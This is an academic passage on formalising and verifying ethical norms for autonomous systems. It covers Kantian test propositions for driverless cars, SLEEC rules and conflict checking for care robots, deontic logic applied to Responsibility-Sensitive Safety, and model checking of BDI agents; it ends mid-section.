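In the third traffic case, b wants to catch a bus from a stop across the street and plans to cross if no cars are coming. b steps out without noticing a car, and a pulls b back. b cannot both cross and stay on the kerb, so the left half is false. But b's reason "no cars are coming" contradicts a's reason "cars are coming", so the right half is true and the plans are consistent. So a has used force without violating b's autonomy, because b never planned to cross in front of a car. Hooker and Kim say that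 pulling b back would have been an obvious violation if there had been no car.

Two observations would settle this case: whether a car is coming, which sensors can detect, and whether b's plan really includes the condition about cars. A robot that helps people across roads could usually assume that it does, but a protester who means to block the traffic has a different plan. Pulling the protester back would violate autonomy only if that plan is ethical, since Kim and colleagues hold that an unethical plan lacks coherent reasons and so is not, strictly speaking, an action plan. The robot would then have to test whether the protester's plan is ethical before it could finish testing its own.

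### Autonomy: braking with a car close behind

In the fourth case, pedestrian b dashes in front of a's fast-moving car while another driver, c, follows closely. Driver a can either carry on or brake hard, which would avoid hitting b but might cause a crash with c. Both b and c have plans they could not carry out if seriously injured.

For braking, the test proposition is that a can rationally believe either that a could brake and c could still carry out c's plan, or that the reasons for the two plans could never apply together. Kim and colleagues judge the first part true, because c might stop in time, "even if this is improbable". For carrying on, both parts are false, because a cannot rationally believe that b will escape unhurt, and nothing prevents the reasons for the two plans from applying together. Carrying on therefore violates b's autonomy. Braking is the only option left, so a should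 brake, and there is no need to apply the other two principles.

In their 2019 version, Kim and colleagues write that the physics of the situation determines whether the test propositions are true, and that there is little point in asking drivers what they think would happen. The relevant observations are speeds, distances and braking performance. For example, if cars a and c are both doing 30 miles an hour and can brake equally hard, and c is five metres behind a, c has to start braking within about 0.4 seconds of a to avoid a collision, which few people can do.

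The method would give no answer in a slightly different case. If c were riding a motorcycle five metres behind, a might be unable to believe that c would escape injury. Braking and carrying on would then both fail the autonomy test, and the utility principle could not choose between them, because it compares only options that have passed the other tests. In 2019 the authors said that their example is not a trolley problem, since braking does not necessarily cause an accident, but the motorcycle seems to turn it into one.

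### What passing the tests leaves open

The three principles state necessary conditions for a plan to be ethical. If they are right, a plan that fails any of them is unethical, but a plan that passes all three may still be wrong. A verifier can therefore treat a false test proposition as a counterexample, but showing that every test proposition is true does not prove that the car behaves ethically.

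McDonald illustrates this with a car sold on the condition that its doors stay locked unless the driver is about to do whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. The driver has agreed to the terms, everyone else could agree to them too, and they maximise utility. McDonald still thinks accepting them is wrong, because drivers who accept them treat their own future selves merely as a means.

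He also points out that Kant recognised a second way for a plan to fail. A plan never to help others passes the generalization test, because a world in which nobody helps anybody is possible, but Kant held that nobody could rationally will to live in such a world. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) shows how to include this second test in a formal logic. One of its premises is that everyone needs another person's help to stay alive. Someone who wills that nobody should help therefore wills their own death, but willing anything requires being alive. Kim and his co-authors do not include this test, though their utility principle would presumably condemn most refusals to help.

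The autonomy principle may also be too strict. McDonald imagines two guests at a party who both plan to eat the last slice of brie. He says the first to reach the table does nothing wrong, even though the plans are inconsistent. Two drivers heading for the same parking space are in the same position. A defender of the principle could reply that each driver's real plan is "take the space if I get there first", and those conditions cannot both hold. This reply is plausible and works the same way as the bus stop example, but it makes the verdict depend on how someone words the plan.

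### Describing the reasons

Hooker and Kim give an example in which the wording of the reasons for an action determines whether it passes the generalization test. An ambulance driver with no patient on board is late for an appointment with the boss and switches on the siren. If the reasons are "I am late to see my boss, the traffic is heavy, and I can get away with it", the plan passes, because ambulance drivers are rarely in that situation. If the reasons are "it is really important to be on time, I will be late without the siren, and I can get away with it", the plan fails, because the city would crack down on drivers who did this whenever they were in a hurry.

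Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is still true to the agent's reasoning. If the driver would also use the siren when late to collect the children from day care, the boss was not part of the reason. Formally, if C ⇒ A is an action plan and C′ is a stricter condition than C, then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan. This rule leads to the right verdict on the driver, but applying it requires knowing what the driver would do in other situations. Hooker and Kim leave it to humans to identify the plans.

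Other attempts to formalise Kant's ethics have the same problem. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) discusses the plan "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", which passes a universal-law test although it should not. Singh accepts this as a limitation and says future work will need a way to identify morally relevant circumstances. Olson leaves circumstances out and evaluates only an action and its purpose, but notes that a murderer could still describe the action as destroying a collection of cells. Olson cites philosophers who think that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement. If they are right, whoever writes the action plan makes some of the moral judgements, and the division between principles and observation is less sharp than Kim and his co-authors suggest.

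Engineers can test why software acts more easily than why a person does. If the designer of an ambulance says that the siren sounds because a patient is in danger, an engineer can run the program on a trip without a patient. If the siren still sounds, the program does not require a patient to be in danger to sound it.

McDonald, following the philosopher Thomas Powers, argues that Kantian ethics needs supplementary principles that hold in general but allow exceptions. Powers thinks these require non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. Hooker answers this kind of objection in *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems*, a position paper in Nerode and Liu's edited volume *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024). He says that the generalization principle always judges an action together with its rationale, so whatever makes a case exceptional can be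 included in C(x). In his view, ordinary logic is enough because test propositions state the outcome of a reasoning process and do not have to reproduce the process.

A case from Hooker's 2018 paper shows how this works. Lying for convenience fails the generalization test because nobody would believe such lies if everyone told them. Someone who lies to the authorities about a refugee's hiding place only wants to keep them from learning it. Even if everyone told such lies and the authorities stopped believing them, they would still not know where the refugee was. The plan therefore passes the test without needing an exception to any rule about lying.

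This reply covers only the exceptions that a designer has thought of. A driverless car will encounter others, for which nobody will have written the condition that should have changed its behaviour. Each added condition also makes the plan narrower, which is how the late ambulance driver's plan passed.

### Possible or probable

Braking hard passes the autonomy test because c might avoid a crash, however unlikely that is. This standard is so lenient that it would also permit overtaking on a blind bend, since the driver can rationally believe that the road ahead might be empty. Carrying on towards the pedestrian fails only because Kim and colleagues stipulate that it is "certain to kill or seriously injure" that person, although real pedestrians sometimes jump clear.

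The generalization test seems to use a stricter standard of possibility. Shops could physically leave watches on open display while everyone steals them, and drivers could keep giving way to sirens that no longer signal an emergency, but both are very unlikely. If physical possibility were enough, the shoplifter's plan and the siren plan would pass, yet the paper rejects both. P appears to mean "realistically possible" in those cases and "not ruled out by physics" in the braking case.

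The utility principle accounts for probability by comparing expected utilities, and it would normally condemn overtaking on a blind bend. But relying on it here makes people's protection from reckless driving depend entirely on the sum of benefits and harms. A separate autonomy principle was meant partly to stop large benefits to many people from outweighing a serious wrong to one. A natural repair would be to count a plan as violating autonomy when the probability of interference exceeds some threshold. Someone would then have to choose the threshold, because none of the three formulas specifies how much risk is acceptable.

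The problem is worse for a designer than for a single driver. Kim and colleagues mention a fuller principle of joint autonomy for cases such as throwing a bomb into a crowd, where the thrower knows that someone will be hurt but not who. The designer of a million cars is in a similar position. Any one hard stop may be harmless, but a rule that makes a million cars brake hard will almost certainly injure a following driver eventually. The joint principle seems to count against that rule, and against almost any other rule for a large fleet. Kim and colleagues' best reply is probably that road users have consented to the risk. People who buy a driverless car may have consented, but probably not everyone who walks or drives near one has given informed consent.

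### What a model checker would need

Kim and his co-authors write that they "do not define a deductive system or propose formal semantics". They use logical notation to make the principles precise, and consider anything more unnecessary for their project. A formal semantics would specify exactly which situations make each formula true. A model checker needs this because it evaluates formulas at the states of a model. To run one on ◇ₐP(S), someone would first have to define which states are physically possible and which beliefs are rational. At present, a test proposition is a carefully worded question for a person to answer, unlike formulas in logics that already have model checkers.

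Singh's work gives an idea of what the missing step involves. Singh started from a deontic logic (a logic of obligation and permission) that other researchers had built into the proof assistant Isabelle. In this logic, sentences are true or false at possible worlds. Adding Kant's universal-law principle took about 100 lines. The software helped find a flaw that is easy to miss on paper. The principle leads to a contradiction if it applies to plans whose circumstances already include the act, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast", so Singh had to exclude them.

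Singh also used Isabelle to prove that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. Both proofs assume that if everyone lies about something, nobody will believe it. Isabelle can check that the conclusions follow from this assumption, but not that the assumption is true. Olson's proof that false promises are wrong assumes, less realistically, that people believe promises to repay only if nobody breaks them. Olson acknowledges that promising can survive occasional failures, and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few". The siren case would need these too, since drivers would probably tolerate a few false alarms but not hundreds.

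### Who evaluates the propositions

Hooker's 2024 paper proposes that the car's software contain only rules of the form C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x). A separate system would evaluate the test propositions offline, using machine learning to find out whether they are true, and could also check that they are logically consistent with one another. Machine learning would then supply only facts, as the argument for keeping norms separate from observation requires.

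McDonald doubted in 2022 that machines could judge what it is rational to believe, or imagine a world in which everyone acts on the same plan. This objection is much weaker now, because language models routinely reason about hypothetical situations, and offline evaluation gives people time to check the answers. A lack of data may be a bigger problem. Traffic records can show how drivers respond when someone pulls out in front of them, but they contain no examples of a city where every ambulance uses its siren on every trip, so a trained model would have to extrapolate.

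The method also needs rules to evaluate, and Kim and colleagues accept that the part of a system that makes ethically relevant decisions must be rule-based. They defend this requirement by arguing that engineers are used to debugging huge rule-based systems, that an ordinary car already runs on more than 100,000 lines of code, and that, according to a 2018 news report, many companies working on driverless cars had returned to hand-written rules. That report is too old to show how driverless cars work now. The amount of code in a car is also weak evidence, because engineers can write code to control an engine without writing down reasons for giving way.

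If a trained network chooses the car's manoeuvres directly, there may be no explicit action plan to test. Kim and colleagues suggest extracting rules that approximate the network's behaviour and testing those. Hooker suggests training a network to "concoct reasons for its output" and applying the ethical tests to the reasons. Both approaches test the extracted rule or the stated reason, which may differ from what actually determines the network's behaviour. For example, an ambulance's network might output "a patient was in danger" as its reason for using the siren when it had actually learned to use the siren in heavy traffic.

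## Writing norms as specifications that can be checked

A program can check norms written in a language with formal semantics, which give every sentence a fixed meaning. The test propositions of Kim and colleagues have no formal semantics, so a program cannot check them. One language that does have them is used to write SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. A SLEEC rule states what a robot must do when something happens, how soon, and when an exception applies.

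### One rule for a care robot

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) develops rules for ALMI, a home robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook and calls for help in an emergency. One rule covers what ALMI should do if it finds the person lying on the floor.

The rule starts from a principle, respect for human autonomy. Principles can come from law, AI governance frameworks, professional codes, religious doctrines or social conventions. No sensor detects autonomy, so the people writing the rule choose a proxy, something concrete that stands for the principle. Here the proxy is whether the person assents to the call. They then match the proxy to a capability of the robot, in this case speech recognition, which lets ALMI ask and register the answer. If the robot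 has no suitable capability, engineers have to add one or the writers have to give up the rule. With slightly simplified names, the finished rule is:

> when PersonOnFloor then CallForHelp within 4 minutes
> unless (not personAssents) then not CallForHelp within 4 minutes

PersonOnFloor is the trigger, CallForHelp is the response, and the second line is an exception, or "defeater". Capitalised words are events, which happen at an instant. Words that start with a lowercase letter are measures, values the robot can look up, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer. A trigger can include a condition on measures, and "otherwise" can introduce a fallback in case the robot misses a deadline.

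A rule can have several "unless" clauses, and their order matters. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a robot that coaches diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. Under one rule, when a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. The last clause whose condition is true prevails. The team chose this order to keep the robot's reaction proportionate, and left severe physical problems to the robot's basic program, outside the rules.

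Writing a rule in this form forces people to make choices that the principle left open. The figure of four minutes, for example, does not follow from respect for autonomy. It depends partly on how quickly an injured person's condition worsens, which is a medical fact, and partly on how much delay is acceptable in order to ask. The rule records the number without the reasons for choosing it.

### From the rule to a formula

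Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate SLEEC rules into a form of first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there is". Simplified a little, their method turns ALMI's rule into two formulas, where *t* and *s* are times in minutes:

∀t( Fall(t) ∧ Assents(t) → ∃s( t ≤ s ≤ t + 4 ∧ Call(s) ) )

∀t( Fall(t) ∧ ¬Assents(t) → ¬∃s( t ≤ s ≤ t + 4 ∧ Call(s) ) )

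In words, after every fall, there is a call within four minutes if and only if the person assents at the time of the fall.

Writing a rule as a specification can reveal that it requires less than its writers intended. A common example in this literature is the rule that a robot should open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is undressed. In the SLEEC language, an "unless" clause with no response of its own cancels the rule whenever the clause's condition holds. The robot then doesn't have to open the curtains when the user is undressed, but the rule doesn't forbid it either. To protect the user's privacy, the writers have to add "in which case do not open them".

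### Finding conflicts, redundancy and gaps

A satisfiability checker is a program that looks for a way to make all the formulas in a set true, or proves that there is none. For SLEEC rules, a solution is a timeline of events and measures that breaks no rule. Feng and colleagues look for several kinds of mistake by adding a statement to the rules and running the checker.

| Mistake in the rules | Statement added | Result that reveals the mistake |
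|---|---|---|
| A rule can never apply without a violation (conflict) | The rule's trigger occurs | No timeline exists |
| The other rules already imply this one (redundancy) | The robot breaks this rule, but keeps the others | No timeline exists |
| The rules prevent something the robot is for (over-restriction) | The robot does it | No timeline exists |
| The rules allow something harmful (gap) | The harm occurs | A timeline exists |

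Suppose a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a patient's fall and leave within 15 minutes of calling. If it is also meant to stay with the patient for half an hour, the rules are over-restrictive, because it must leave within 25 minutes of the fall. Now suppose a request to open the curtains must produce an immediate signal, and the curtains must be open within 20 minutes of the signal. A further rule that they must be open within 30 minutes of the request is redundant, though it wouldn't be if the signal rule allowed 40 minutes.

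Many conflicts arise only in particular circumstances. ALMI must also call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the alarm goes off a minute later. The robot must call between minutes 1 and 3, but the fall rule bans calls until minute 4. To find such cases, the checker must look for a sequence of events after which the robot will break a rule whatever happens next. Feng and colleagues' program looks for bans that cover the whole period in which a response is due. Every conflict it finds this way is real, but it can miss less direct ones.

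Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute, which leaves the robot time to respond to the alarm. However, the rule then no longer stops the robot from calling two minutes after the person has refused, even if there is no fire. An exception for fires would match the reason for calling more closely, but the language evaluates an "unless" condition when the rule is triggered, so an alarm that started after the fall would not count. The checker can confirm that the new rules are consistent, but it cannot determine whether a one-minute veto respects the person's autonomy enough.

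The same rule is also over-restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids ALMI to call for help when help is most urgent. Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by applying the ban only when the person is responsive. The robot then needs a way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person reacts. How reliably it can do this is an empirical question that did not arise under the old rule.

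### How well the checks work

Feng and colleagues tried their program on the rules for nine systems, including ALMI, a forest-protection drone, a hospital triage robot and software that makes driverless cars give priority to emergency vehicles. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers had written the 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The program took less than a minute per system and found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, 8 redundant rules, 2 over-restrictions and 38 gaps. Each conflict involved two or three rules and depended on two or three measures out of 20 or more, which helps explain why careful readers had missed them.

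The rule-writers were co-authors of the paper, although they had no part in developing the program. They rejected a few more apparent gaps as false alarms, which they traced to concerns worded too generally. The group had to discuss which gaps were real. For example, the program could show that the rules let patients disconnect their health sensors, but the group had to decide whether that was a harm or a right.

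A gap check also covers only the harms someone has thought to write down. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can say what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set of rules is sufficient, and call for formal criteria for deciding when to stop adding rules.

The program's output was hard to read at first because it listed the value of every measure at every moment. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, removed the irrelevant values and asked a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer to repair rules with the old and new versions. All four were faster with the new version, partly because it also completed rules automatically as they typed. When the rules had a gap, the new version listed existing rules that might be relevant, but the list was much less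 helpful when it contained more than four rules.

### What language models add

A satisfiability checker treats the names in a rule as meaningless symbols. If one rule requires a robot with a low battery to mute its notifications, and another requires it to warn the user, the checker finds no conflict. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to propose the missing relations between terms, for example that muting and warning are mutually exclusive. A logical filter removed proposals that contradicted one another, and people reviewed the rest.

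For the same nine systems, GPT-4 proposed 103 relations, and most reviewers accepted 53 of them. They accepted 15 of its 20 proposals for the triage robot, but only 1 of 9 for software that monitors drivers' attention. The accepted relations still revealed 13 new problems, including six rules that could never apply without a conflict. The earlier study had found no conflicts of that kind.

GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But some relations depend on facts about the particular robot that no model can infer from the names. For example, muting notifications does not exclude a warning if the robot can flash a light. An incorrect relation can produce a false conflict, or hide a gap by ruling out a timeline that could happen.

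The same paper compared ways of writing rules. A lawyer and a doctor used a structured procedure to write 57 rules for a dementia-care robot, and checked them only by hand. The program later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies in those rules. Groups that used both the procedure and the program removed all their conflicts within three rounds of revision, but took at least twice as long. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the comparison included only two groups and two systems.

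Language models can also explain conflicts between rules. Another SLEEC tool checks rules in pairs and reports a conflict as a sequence of events and clock ticks. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) had a model turn these sequences into plain descriptions and suggest repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to fix four planted errors. Both groups fixed all four when they used the model, one of them in half the time. They each fixed two without it, on a different system. They used the model first, so practice cannot explain its advantage, though tiredness might. Participants liked the explanations but had some trouble with the rules' syntax.

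The suggested repairs include adding, changing, combining and deleting rules. Any of these can remove a conflict, but they favour different norms. For example, deleting the smoke alarm rule would also make ALMI's rules consistent. A team that measures success by the number of conflicts fixed may therefore accept a repair that it would reject on ethical grounds.

### A traffic rule in temporal logic

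Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for driverless cars from Mobileye, then a division of Intel. One of them is "Right-of-way is given, not taken." Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, express its core in temporal logic as

□( ¬g → ¬p )

where □ means "always", *g* means that the car has been granted right of way, and *p* means that it drives through the area where paths cross. At every moment, if the car does not have right of way, it does not go.

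The formula is only as exact as *g* and *p*. Someone still has to decide whether flashing the headlights or just slowing down counts as granting right of way. The paper also treats a "reckless" cut-in as a single symbol that other software would have to define. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave out two RSS rules because they find them too vague. One requires cars to be careful where visibility is limited, and the other requires them to avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

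In other cases they replace a vague word with a number. For example, they write the permission for an ambulance to leave a highway "early" as ◇≤4 exit, meaning that it reaches the exit within four time steps. They call the 4 "rather arbitrary". A different number would specify a different permission, and a model checker would produce an equally definite result for either.

### Why "ought" needs its own logic

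A temporal formula describes what happens, but it does not express that the car *ought* to behave that way, and the obvious way to add this claim fails.

In ordinary temporal logic, □ cannot mean "it is obligatory that", because □p implies p (whatever is always true is true now). Under that reading, "the car ought to change lanes" would imply that it does change lanes, and no car could ever break a rule. It would also be impossible to specify what a car should do after breaking a rule, because "obligatory p, and not p" would be a contradiction, from which everything follows.

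Shea-Blymyer and Abbas distinguish four kinds of statement about a car. "The car *will* change lanes" is true even if the car just slides into the next lane on a slippery patch. "The car *can* change lanes" can be true even if it never does. "The car *sees to it that* it changes lanes" is true if its own action guarantees the change. "The car *ought* to change lanes" can be true even if it fails to. Deontic logics are designed for "ought" statements. They chose one that handles all four kinds, Dominance Act Utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Horty developed.

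The logic represents the future as a branching tree of moments. A history is one complete path through the tree and has a numerical value. At each moment, an agent chooses among actions. An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it, since what happens next also depends on other agents and on chance. An agent *ensures* a statement A if A is true in every history in the action it takes. One action dominates another if it leads to better results whatever the other agents do, and an action is optimal if no available action strictly dominates it. An agent α ought to ensure A, written ⊙[α: A], if every optimal action ensures A.

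Suppose a car joining a highway can yield or push in, and the driver behind may be calm or aggressive. Yielding has a value of 8 either way. Pushing in has a value of 7 if the driver behind is calm and 0 if that driver is aggressive, because the cars then collide. Yielding is better in both cases, so it is the only optimal action. Since yielding guarantees that there is no collision, the car ought to ensure that there is none.

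Now suppose the car's designers care more about speed and give a successful push-in a value of 10. Neither action then dominates the other, so both are optimal. Pushing in does not guarantee safety, so the car no longer has an obligation to avoid a collision. The logic derives obligations from the values someone has assigned to histories, and if those values are indefensible, the obligations will be too. This fits the is-ought gap, since the "ought" in the conclusion depends on a value judgement in the premises.

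α is permitted to ensure A unless α ought to ensure that A is false. Obligations can also change from one moment to the next. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that if a car ought to ensure that it is in the exit lane at the next moment, and it acts optimally now, then at the next moment it ought to be in that lane. They also give a counterexample in which the car does not act optimally and the obligation does not carry over, because a different action may be best after a wrong choice.

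### Formalising Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

RSS also includes a formula for safe distances, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalise only the rules that a high-level planner would follow. They formalise "do not hit someone from behind" as an obligation on the car to ensure that it does not collide with the car ahead. Once a collision is unavoidable, no action can guarantee this, so the obligation lapses. In their weaker version, the car ought to refrain from deliberately causing a collision, and any optimal action that leaves a chance of avoiding one is enough. The English wording leaves unclear which version is intended.

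Under another RSS rule, a car changing lanes does not have to wait forever for a perfect gap. The paper treats this as a permission. The car may act in a way that does not commit it to waiting until someone gives way, but it has no duty to be assertive and may still wait.

The right-of-way rule was harder to specify. In an early version, every car ought to ensure that it does not drive through unless everyone else has given way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reject this because, by a theorem of the logic, if a car ought to ensure "A or B" and A has become impossible, it ought to ensure B. A car sliding on a wet road cannot help driving through, so it would have a duty to make everyone else give way. Their replacement, which they describe as more passive, is an obligation to ensure □(¬g → ¬p), where g means that the car is granted right of way and p means that it proceeds. But "if not g, then not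 p" is equivalent to "g or not p", so the theorem seems to apply again, and the sliding car ought to ensure that it is granted right of way. The logic also has a conditional "ought", which might work better because an obligation not to proceed would lapse when the car could not stop. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also give the cars as a group a duty to grant someone right of way, since otherwise they could all obey the rule by waiting forever.

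Their main finding concerns accidents between other cars. RSS makes a car responsible only for potential accidents between itself and others. Yet a car that keeps braking for no reason may make the car behind brake too, and a third car may then run into the second. Let φ stand for such an accident, which the first car could facilitate or not. Write D(φ) for "the car deliberately ensures φ", meaning that its action guarantees φ although φ was not inevitable. Refraining from facilitating the accident is then D(¬D(φ)). Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as allowing the car to refrain from refraining, and the logic has the theorem

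D(¬D(¬D(φ))) ≡ D(φ)

If refraining from refraining is interpreted as the same as doing, RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident between two others, and the paper concludes that the rules need refining.

This result calls for caution because D(φ) means that the car's action *guarantees* the accident, whereas pointless braking usually only makes one more likely. The paper also leaves out the RSS rule about avoiding accidents where possible, which might forbid this behaviour if "an accident" includes accidents between other people. Even so, this problem and ALMI's conflict between the fall and the smoke alarm both show that we can use logic to find a flaw in a set of norms without building the system, simulating it or waiting for an accident.

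These two flaws are of different kinds. No robot can obey contradictory rules, so a conflict is a defect whatever one's values are. RSS lets a car facilitate an accident, which is a flaw only because people think a car should not do that. Logic shows what the rules imply, but someone has to judge whether the implication is acceptable.

### Checking a highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote what they describe as the first model checker for this logic. It determines whether a controller has an obligation, not whether it meets one. The controller is a diagram of states and actions, with a weight on each transition. For each action available at the start, the program computes the best and worst total value that could follow. It discards any action whose best result is worse than another action's worst result, then uses an ordinary model checker to check whether all the remaining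 actions guarantee the formula.

They applied it to a published controller that merges a car onto a highway, cruises and exits. The design passed the checks on what is possible. The car can get onto the highway, can reach the exit within four steps, and has at least one future without a collision. But the program found that the car has no obligation to avoid collisions, either forever or at the next step, in any state except the one where it has safely given up on merging. Another driver can always hit the car, so none of its actions guarantees safety. Even assuming that no collision ever happens, the car has no obligation to ensure this, because it cannot do so alone.

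This result reflects the logic more than the controller. Most people think drivers ought to avoid collisions even though they cannot guarantee it, meaning that drivers should take reasonable care. The logic can express only duties to guarantee an outcome, so it cannot express a duty to make a collision less likely.

The controller had permission to exit early, as an ambulance might need to. It also had permission to be assertive, but only trivially, because it never waits deliberately. Waiting deliberately requires an alternative, and the controller always waits for right of way.

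The team then gave the car a choice of whether to yield, and changed the model so that a collision happened only if the car did not yield and the other driver was aggressive. The car had an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step when the weight on yielding was high enough, but it lost that obligation and gained permission to drive aggressively when the weights made not yielding optimal. In another variant, weights that favoured polite cruising removed the ambulance's permission to exit early. A designer who adjusts a weight to improve one behaviour may therefore change the car's obligations elsewhere without noticing, and a program like this can detect the change before anyone drives the car.

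### Who validates the norms

People disagree about many ethical dilemmas, so a verifier often has no agreed correct answer to compare a system with. A common response is to ask stakeholders, such as users, carers, regulators and lawyers, what they value and which values take priority where the system will work. Engineers write these priorities down and the stakeholders sign them off. On this view, the system is correct by construction and needs no further ethical verification. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that sign-off cannot guarantee correctness, citing an example from their own work.

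They had programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, the good must outweigh the bad, and the bad must not be a means to the good. The home could switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. They assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because it uses electricity, and +10 to people's safety.

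When a fire broke out in the dark, the home would not evacuate people. They had to see to leave, and could see only if the lights were on. The lights were therefore a bad consequence used as a means to a good one, which the principle forbids, even though the total value was +9. Dennis and Fisher had not foreseen this, although the model was short and they were experienced in the field. They think many people would have approved the model. The developers could not at first agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to the evacuation.

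The example is good evidence that people can approve a set of values without understanding what they imply. It is weaker evidence against consulting stakeholders, since anyone asked would have said that the home should evacuate people from a fire, and that answer reveals the mistake. Dennis and Fisher suggest choosing scenarios, deciding the right action in each, and checking that the system selects it. The over-restriction check for SLEEC rules similarly tests whether the rules allow a stated purpose to be achieved. Both methods need people to supply the scenarios or purposes.

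Stakeholders can also notice problems that engineers miss. In the dementia-care and lung-disease projects that Feng and colleagues studied, writers who went through the system's capabilities one by one produced rules covering more capabilities and principles than those who worked without guidance. But the rule writers in these experiments were professionals and academics. ALMI's developers defined its tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona, but defining tasks did not let those users decide when the robot may override a refusal.

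Stakeholders may also approve a rule because they have not considered a case such as an unconscious patient, or because the rule benefits them at someone else's expense. As with votes, treating their approval as authoritative requires a further norm, in this case about whose agreement counts and what it can authorise. That norm is easier to defend when a competent adult decides how a robot treats her in her own home than when a carmaker's customers decide how its cars treat pedestrians.

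Dennis and Fisher say that developers cannot always elicit requirements more rigorously, because some systems will learn their users' values only after delivery. They suggest that such a system could write what it learns as explicit rules, recheck them against standard scenarios, and raise an alert if a user's preferences lead to the wrong action in one of them. This would protect users from some mistakes like the smart-home one, but it would also let whoever wrote the scenarios overrule the users.

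## Proving that decisions follow the norms

Once a norm is a specification, a verifier can try to prove that a machine complies with it. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) propose examining only the part of the machine that makes the choices, and proving that it never chooses an option that it believes will lead to a bad outcome. They limit the proof to choices because nobody has an exact model of the world the machine acts in, so nobody can prove much about everything it will cause. They leave other methods to check whether its beliefs are true.

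People judge one another in a similar way. According to Fisher and colleagues, we call someone's behaviour safe if they considered all the information available to them and competently made the safest decision they could. Aircraft certifiers usually assume that a pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. When software makes the pilot's decisions, certifiers can check this instead of assuming it.

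### Separating choices from control

The proposal works for machines built in three layers. In an unmanned aircraft, the top layer is a program, called an agent, that decides where to go. The autopilot below it calculates the continuous adjustments needed to fly there. The bottom layer is the hardware, such as engines and sensors. Fisher and colleagues assign formal verification to the agent, mathematical analysis and simulated tests to the autopilot, and real-world testing to the hardware.

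Model checking is feasible for the agent because it chooses among a few options and rarely uses exact sensor values. The lower layers report to it that fuel is low, for example, not how many litres remain. In a later paper with the same title, Dennis gives a minimal example of a robot that stops if it believes there is an obstacle and follows a path if it believes there is a path. The model checker has to try only four combinations of these beliefs. If the programmer has given the two rules the wrong priority, the robot will drive into an obstacle on the path. Dennis says this kind of error is typical of those the method finds.

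The agents in this research follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A belief is a statement in the agent's memory, such as "the brakes have failed", and it may be false. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the agent is actively pursuing. These words describe data structures and do not imply that the agent is conscious. The programmer also supplies plans, each with a condition for using it. For example, if the goal is to eat and the agent believes it has money but no food, it goes to the shop, buys food, goes home and eats.

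Because the agent's beliefs and intentions are explicit, a specification can refer to them. The central requirement of Fisher and colleagues is

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬Iφ

where B means "the agent believes", ◇ "at some future moment", □ "at all future moments" and I "the agent intends". If the agent believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it never intends φ. Taken literally, this is too strict. A car that once believed that pulling out would cause a crash could never pull out again, even after the traffic had passed. □(B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ), which forbids the intention only while the belief lasts, seems closer to what a designer would want.

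### The procedure

Verification takes four steps:

1. Model the agent's behaviour and describe its inputs and outputs.
2. Model check the agent in an unrestricted environment, where any combination of inputs can arrive at any time.
3. Add theorems or assumptions about the environment to derive properties of the whole system.
4. Return to step 1 if the agent changes, and to step 3 if knowledge of the environment improves.

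The team used a program model checker called AJPF, which searches the agent's own code. In one example, they proved that whenever a robot searching for earthquake survivors believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. At each location, AJPF tried both cases, with the sensors detecting a survivor and with them detecting none.

The robot could still leave behind someone buried under rubble. Fisher and colleagues say this would not make the system incorrect, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had. In step 3, they add the assumptions that the sensors detect people accurately and the motors work. It then follows that the robot will either find a person or leave an area that really is empty. Someone has to establish these assumptions by other means.

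The researchers could not prove that a satellite always stays on its path, since a broken fuel line might push it off. But they proved that if the satellite believes it has left the path, it will form an intention to return. Failed attempts to prove stronger results were also useful. One revealed that a message arriving during a repair could make the satellite try to go to two places at once.

### An aircraft with only bad options

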